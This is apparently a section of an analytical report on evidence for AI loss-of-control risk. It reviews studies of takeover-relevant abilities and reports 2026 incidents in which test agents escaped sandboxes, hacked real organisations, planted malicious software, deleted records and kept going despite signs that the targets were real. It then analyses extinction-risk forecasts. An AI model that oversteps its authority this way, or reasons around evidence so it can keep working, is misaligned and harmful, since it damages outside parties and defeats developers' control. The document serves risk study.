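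Uuk and colleagues also chose studies partly for their influence, and striking results attract more attention than null ones. This bias should make loss of control look more plausible, yet no property was rated "highly plausible". The only assessment with a "highly" rating counted against a property, based on tests by Phuong and colleagues in which models did poorly at understanding their own situation.

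No study had high external validity. Uuk and colleagues suspect this may be unavoidable for the most dangerous properties, since researchers can't responsibly give a model a real chance to escape. Yudkowsky and Soares similarly claim that nobody can safely rehearse the critical test. Better-designed tests could still produce a stronger verdict in either direction, because under the scoring rules a study with "reasonable" construct and content validity can earn a "highly" rating with only "caution" for external validity, as Phuong and colleagues' study did.

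The review's biggest limit is its age, since it covers models released up to mid-2025, which are now more than a year old. Uuk and colleagues say that several of the properties were already trending upward, and they describe their verdict as a baseline for monitoring rather than an upper limit on the risk. Their finding against situational awareness is probably the least safe to apply to current models, since it could reverse even if the same studies were scored differently.

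### Break-ins during safety tests

In 2026 models broke into real organisations' computers, a kind of evidence that Uuk and colleagues didn't have. In July OpenAI disclosed that one of its test agents had left its sandbox and reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. McKerchar argues in *When AI doesn’t know the target is real*, a post for the security firm Sophos, that this was mainly a failure of containment and that well-established security principles still apply.

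Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and reported three incidents on 30 July. It found a fourth in August and later searched about 481 million transcripts without finding any others as serious. All four happened in exercises where a model was asked to break into a fictional target. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. They were also running without the safeguards that normally block cyberattacks.

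In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 put malicious software into a public repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model then entered a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with a name similar to its fictional target's and deleted some of the company's records. An internal research model broke into other organisations' accounts but stopped when it identified them as real. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after trying and failing to abort its task.

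At first Anthropic described the July incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models seemed to believe they were in a simulation. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published in September, it instead attributed them to two forms of misalignment: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and recklessness, in which it keeps working on the task even when doing so might cause harm.

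The best evidence comes from an experiment in which Anthropic restarted Mythos 5 from several points in the incident and changed what it could see. Clearer signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to mention possible harm, but hardly changed what it did. Only unambiguous proof made it stop. Fresh copies of the model that saw the same signs without the earlier history were also much more likely to recognise that the system was real. This behaviour is hard to explain as an honest mistake, whatever the model wrote about its beliefs.

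But the models did not behave like the power-seeking AI in Carlsmith's argument. Anthropic found no coordination between agents, no attempt to hide what they had done and no goal beyond the assigned task. Mythos 5 gained access to other people's systems to complete its task, which is power-seeking in a very narrow sense, but there is no sign that it tried to keep that access or use it for anything else.

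McKerchar's point about containment still holds, since none of the four incidents would have happened if the tests had been properly isolated. But poor containment doesn't fully explain the models' behaviour. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access and the model again took unauthorised actions. Anthropic and the other developers will sometimes make mistakes, so for existential risk, what a system does when containment fails matters as much as how often containment fails.

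In a simulated version of its incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. This suggests that developers can reduce the problem. Anthropic is cautious about the result, though, because the newer models always said first that the setting was simulated, and this time they were right. Anthropic also found that its new live monitors reliably catch such behaviour. Its audits before release had given no warning of misalignment this severe.

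These incidents partly address the gap in external validity, because the targets and the damage were real. But they are still unrepresentative, because Anthropic had told the models to attack something and turned off the usual safeguards. Anthropic thinks the same behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use.

Axios reports that, according to the 2026 International AI Safety Report, today's systems cannot cause humanity to lose control. The break-ins don't contradict this, because a developer can lose control of a model for a day without humanity losing control of anything important.

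How serious the incidents look depends on which official definition a regulator uses. They wouldn't meet the International AI Safety Report's definition, because people had a clear path to regaining control. They would fit a literal reading of the EU Code. California wouldn't require them to be reported as loss of control, because nobody reported a death or injury. The Sanders and Casar bill would forbid models that can get around restrictions and hack into computers, so these models would have been illegal before the tests began.

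### From a contained incident to a permanent loss

No reported damage from the 2026 incidents comes close to $1.4 billion, and nobody had to overcome a model's resistance to stop it. All the incidents are deviations on the scale from Stix and colleagues. The 19 studies that Uuk and colleagues reviewed are mostly experiments, so the scale doesn't apply to them, but they are evidence about whether a worse event could happen.

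| Evidence | Degree | Condition for catastrophe it bears on | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 19 studies in Uuk and colleagues | None (mostly experiments) | Whether models have the abilities and tendencies that a takeover would need | How these would combine outside a test |
| Hugging Face break-in | Deviation | Whether developers can contain capable agents | That the agent could have kept its access against opposition |
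| Anthropic's four incidents | Deviation | Whether models do harm in pursuit of a goal when containment fails | That a model would resist people who tried to stop it |
| UK AI Security Institute test | Deviation | Whether models exceed their authority when they have internet access | What the same model would do with its safeguards on |

All this evidence is about the early steps towards catastrophe, mainly whether AI has harmful goals and whether developers can contain it. It provides very little evidence about whether a loss of control would be permanent, because in every case people could still end the run, repair the systems and train a different model. A bounded loss of control, in which people had to regain control from a system that made this difficult, would be more informative, but nobody should cause one as an experiment.

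The time people take to notice an incident is more modest evidence about recovery. The Opus 4.6 incident happened in January 2026, and Anthropic discovered it in August. The delay did little damage because the run had ended and the model had not tried to continue. With the same delay, an AI trying to stay beyond human control would have had seven months to prepare before anyone started looking for it.

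## Forecasting tournaments and surveys: how the definition changes the number

Tests and incidents provide little evidence about whether a loss of control over AI would be permanent, so estimates of the overall risk rely on people's judgement. These estimates range from 0.0001% to 99.99%. Some of this spread is real disagreement, but much of it comes from people answering different questions.

### The tournament of 2022

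From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, about 30 of them AI specialists, estimated the chances of various disasters. Participants discussed their forecasts in teams, explained them in writing and could win prizes for good explanations. Few changed their minds, according to the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*.

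The institute asked about AI *catastrophe*, in which AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and AI *extinction*, in which AI kills everyone or leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, reports that the median AI expert gave a 12% chance of catastrophe by 2100 and a 3% chance of extinction. The superforecasters' medians were 2.13% and 0.38%. A journalist could therefore truthfully report that experts put "the risk from AI" at 12% or at 3%. The choice of definition matters even more for 2030, because the superforecasters considered catastrophe a hundred times as likely as extinction.

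Neither outcome is quite the same as an existential catastrophe. People might recover from either, and neither includes a permanent takeover that kills nobody. Someone who thought people would probably lose power but stay alive could give very low probabilities in this tournament and still be very worried.

The superforecasters' low figures also partly reflect doubt that AGI would arrive in time. After the tournament, the institute asked participants to assume AGI by 2070 and estimate the chance of human extinction. These are the medians of those who answered:

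| Question | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.225% | 2% |
| Extinction by 2100, assuming AGI by 2070 | 1% | 6% |
| Extinction by 2200, assuming AGI by 2070 | 3% | 7% |

The experts' figure is about nine times the superforecasters' in the first row but just over twice theirs in the last. The wording of "extinction" differed slightly between the questions, so the comparison is rough.

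The experts may not have been typical of their fields. Readers of the announcement pointed out that 42% of them, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, in which many people already worry about existential risk. The medians also don't show some strange answers. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* finds that 7 of 163 forecasters gave AI extinction a probability of exactly zero, which would mean that no evidence could change their minds.

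### Extinction, or something similar

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports an autumn 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. About 15% of those contacted took part. The survey had three versions of a question about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and no participant saw more than one.

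The first version asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause this outcome, and the median answer was 5%. The second asked for the probability that it would happen because people were unable to control advanced AI, and the median was 10%. The second probability should not be higher than the first, because losing control is only one of the ways that AI advances could cause the outcome. The difference may be partly because different people answered the two versions, but naming a cause may also have made the outcome easier to imagine.

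The third version added a 100-year limit to the first, and the median was still 5%. Perhaps the researchers expected nearly all the risk to fall within a century, or perhaps they paid little attention to the limit.

No version separated extinction from disempowerment. A researcher who gave extinction 1% and disempowerment 9% would have answered the same 10% as one who gave extinction 9% and disempowerment 1%. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, mocks a similar phrase and asks which outcomes are as bad as extinction. Each surveyed researcher had to decide that for themselves.

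The choice of average matters too. The mean answer to the first version was 16.2%, over three times the median, because a minority gave very high figures. Six members of the forecasting group Samotsvety (2024) gave probabilities from 1% to 40% that AI would kill over a million people within ten years. The group combined these into 9.7% using a geometric mean, which gives less weight to high answers. A simple average would have been 17%.

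Asking a different audience changes the result even more. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of people at an event on the subject at Harvard. Their median answer to an adapted version of the first question was between 40% and 60% before the event. People who attend such an event are probably more worried than most, and the adapted question also asked about "unimpeded" AI development.

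### Why the sceptics and the worried disagree

The Forecasting Research Institute spent eight weeks in April and May 2023 trying to find out why thoughtful people disagree so much about AI risk. It recruited 11 sceptics, mostly superforecasters, and 11 concerned experts. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31 hours.

The sceptics and the concerned group forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The definition covered extinction and any collapse that kept the world's population below one million or its annual economic output below $1 trillion for at least a million years. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Both groups could summarise the other side's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain much of the gap.

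They also mostly agreed about when powerful AI would arrive, with each group giving about a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of thinking. But the institute also asked when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, and the concerned group's median answer was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, has often driven less intelligent ones to extinction.

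The two groups' estimates were closer when the institute asked about the next thousand years and a broader set of outcomes. These included extinction, a halving of the population because of misaligned AI, and average wellbeing below 4 out of 10 because of AI. The sceptics gave 30% and the concerned group 40%.

The institute changed both the period and the outcomes, so this result is easy to misread. If the sceptics' 30% came from a constant yearly risk, the risk before 2100 would be about 2.7%, which is still over 20 times their 0.12%. The rest of the difference must come from the milder outcomes or from a belief that the danger will grow later. Some of the added outcomes might not be permanent, since people could recover from a miserable century. A future in which people were content but had no power would not count under either definition.

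The participants looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and would bring the sceptics and the concerned group closer to agreement. One of the best was whether the evaluator METR, or a similar group, would find that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown, but they expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap. The sceptics said that demonstrations of dangerous abilities would change their views more than theory would, while the concerned group cared more about progress in alignment.

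### Newer panels and lower thresholds

The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a larger project, described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), which surveys computer scientists, economists, technologists, superforecasters and the public every month. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey from May and June 2026 that used the tournament's definition of catastrophe. The median expert gives a 2% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 if AI progress by 2030 is slow and AI remains a capable assistant, and a 10% chance if progress is rapid and AI matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical work.

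The institute also asked about an event in which AI kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave a 62% chance of one by 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. Superforecasters expect serious accidents but doubt that these would grow into something vastly worse. They expressed the same doubt when they reviewed Carlsmith's premises. Some panellists expected early disasters to lead to protective rules before a tenth of humanity could die.

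A study by researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland, who questioned 272 experts in late 2025, set a much lower threshold for "catastrophe". IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that the term meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. A tenth of humanity is over 800 million people, so the two studies' thresholds for deaths differ by a factor of more than 800. In the MIT study, a cyberattack that killed nobody could also qualify as a catastrophe.

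Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) summarised one result as a one-in-five chance that AI would, within five years, gain dangerous weapons capabilities or cause mass harm that could kill millions. A reader could easily mistake this for a forecast of near-extinction. MIT Sloan explains that the researchers chose five years so that experts could make grounded judgements instead of speculating about the distant future.

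### What Irving and Hubinger said

On 9 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced that he had resigned from Anthropic, and accused it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, replied that he and others there believed AI "could kill all humans". He added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." Maxwell (2026) prints the whole post in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*.

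Strictly speaking, Hubinger's "could" leaves open whether he meant the chance that AI *will* kill everyone or the chance that it will become *able* to. The first reading is more natural, and most people took it that way. The CBS News headline, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026), kept his wording, while the headline on Maxwell's article dropped both "could" and "more than".

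Twelve days later, The Irish Times published the column *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026). Hubinger had given no figure for 2030. The headline may have combined his estimate with Coxon's statement that people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. If a 10% risk were spread evenly over ten years, only about 4% would fall before the end of 2030. Hubinger would presumably put it lower, since he called the risk from current models low, according to the BBC, as quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Researcher Believes More Than 10% Chance AI 'Could Kill All Humans'* (2026).

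In October, Geoffrey Irving, former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, wrote in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026) that there is "about a 50% chance we all die" because of smarter-than-human AI. He thinks that what people do in the next two to ten years will determine the outcome, but he gives no date by which the deaths would happen. He and Hubinger could therefore hold the same view, since one person could give a 15% chance of extinction within ten years and a 50% chance overall.

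Irving says he isn't claiming precision and uses the number to express how many basic questions about AI remain open. But uncertainty alone doesn't imply 50%, as the arithmetic of the four survival stories showed.

Other well-known figures are harder to interpret because the people giving them define the outcome differently. People in the field often give their "p(doom)", and Axios notes that some of them mean extinction while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control over society.

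| Outcome | Period | Who | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills 50 people or does $100 billion of damage | By 2050 | Experts / superforecasters / public, 2026 panel | 62% / 70% / 35% |
| AI gains dangerous weapons capabilities or causes mass harm | Five years | 272 experts, MIT study | 20% |
| AI kills over a million people | Ten years from 2024 | Samotsvety | 9.7% |
| AI kills over 10% of humanity within five years | By 2030 / 2050 / 2100 | Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.01% / 0.73% / 2.13% |
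| Same | Same | AI experts, 2022 | 0.35% / 5% / 12% |
| Same, if AI progress is slow | Same | Experts, 2026 panel | 0.08% / 1% / 2% |
| Same, if AI progress is rapid | Same | Experts, 2026 panel | 1% / 5% / 10% |
| AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive | By 2030 / 2050 / 2100 | Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.0001% / 0.03% / 0.38% |
| Same | Same | AI experts, 2022 | 0.02% / 1.1% / 3% |
| Extinction, assuming AGI by 2070 | By 2100 / 2200 | Superforecasters, 2022 | 1% / 3% |
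| Same | Same | AI experts, 2022 | 6% / 7% |
| Extinction or a collapse lasting a million years | By 2100 | Sceptics / concerned, 2023 | 0.12% / 20% |
| Extinction, halved population or very low wellbeing | 1,000 years | Sceptics / concerned, 2023 | 30% / 40% |
| Extinction or similar disempowerment | No limit | AI researchers, 2023 | 5% |
| Same, through inability to control AI | No limit | AI researchers, 2023 | 10% |
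| Extinction or similar disempowerment | 100 years | AI researchers, 2023 | 5% |
| Same, adapted wording | No limit | Harvard audience | 40–60% |
| AI "could kill all humans" | Ten years | Hubinger | Over 10% |
| Everyone dies | No limit | Irving | About 50% |
| "Doom" or a catastrophic outcome | No limit | Hinton / Amodei / Musk / Yampolskiy | 10–20% / 10–25% / about 20% / 99.99% |

Figures for groups are medians, except for Samotsvety's geometric mean and the MIT figure, which Axios reports without saying how the researchers averaged it.

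### Can anyone check these forecasts?

The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who gives 10–20%, told CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess". People normally judge a forecaster by comparing many forecasts with what happened, which takes a few months for weather. Extinction forecasts can't be checked this way, because extinction can happen only once and would leave nobody to check them.

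Survival to 2100 would also do little to show which group's forecast was better. Someone who now trusts the superforecasters' 0.38% and the experts' 3% equally should then favour the superforecasters by only 50.7% to 49.3%, because both groups expected humanity to survive.

For its long-range questions, the tournament therefore rewarded participants for predicting one another's forecasts. Those who did this best also gave lower estimates of risk. Among the top fifth of superforecasters, the median for AI extinction by 2100 was 0.088%. Hadshar warns against drawing strong conclusions from this. Skill at predicting other people's answers correlates with accuracy on short-range questions, but nobody knows whether it does over decades. The superforecasters' advantage also came from predicting other superforecasters, many of whom they may already have known.

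The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* checks the tournament's short-range forecasts on 38 questions that had answers by mid-2025. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, and both were much more accurate than educated members of the public, but both underestimated AI progress. According to Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute*, a machine-written summary, superforecasters had given the AI advances that happened an average probability of 9.7%, and experts had given them 24.6%.

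The researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues made a similar mistake. In 2023 they gave AI an even chance of being able to solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems within 27 years, but it solved one in three years. This early success fits the pattern, though it doesn't prove that the forecast was unreasonable.

These errors are a reason to raise the older risk estimates, though perhaps not by much. When the superforecasters assumed that AGI would arrive by 2070, their figure for 2100 rose only to 1%. They still disagreed with the experts about what AGI would do, and how well each group forecast past AI benchmarks is weak evidence about that. The most and least worried participants in the tournament largely agreed on 45 shorter-range indicators, so the outcomes can't show which group is right about extinction.

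Benthall adds that much of the relevant expertise lies outside AI. Epidemiologists are better qualified to judge whether an engineered virus could kill everyone, and people who study societies may know more than programmers about how domination succeeds or fails. An AI researcher's estimate therefore depends on amateur judgements in several other fields.

Estimates of small probabilities also depend heavily on how the question is asked. The institute found that college graduates gave answers nearly a million times lower when it showed them the odds of other rare events and asked for odds instead of a percentage. An institute employee, commenting personally on the announcement, thought the effect would be weaker for the tournament's participants, because they are more used to probabilities and many already had views on the risk. But even a thousandth of that effect would exceed most of the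 disagreements between groups in the table.

The exact figures therefore deserve little trust, but comparisons by the same people are more informative. The 2026 panel's experts considered catastrophe by 2100 five times as likely under rapid progress as under slow progress, and that ratio could be about right even if both probabilities are wrong. Similarly, when the tournament's organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000 among existential risks, superforecasters and experts both gave AI the largest share, despite their very different estimates.

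One participant on the sceptical side of the 2023 study wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk." Another saw no reason for policy to differ between a 1% and a 25% chance that 60% of humanity dies. That may be right for cheap measures such as more safety research, which would be worth funding at either probability. It is harder to accept for expensive ones, such as the immediate pause in AI development that Irving wants. If a pause halved the risk, it would reduce it by 25 percentage points on Irving's estimate but by only 0.19 on the superforecasters' figure for 2100, so people who disagree about the risk have good reason to disagree about the pause.
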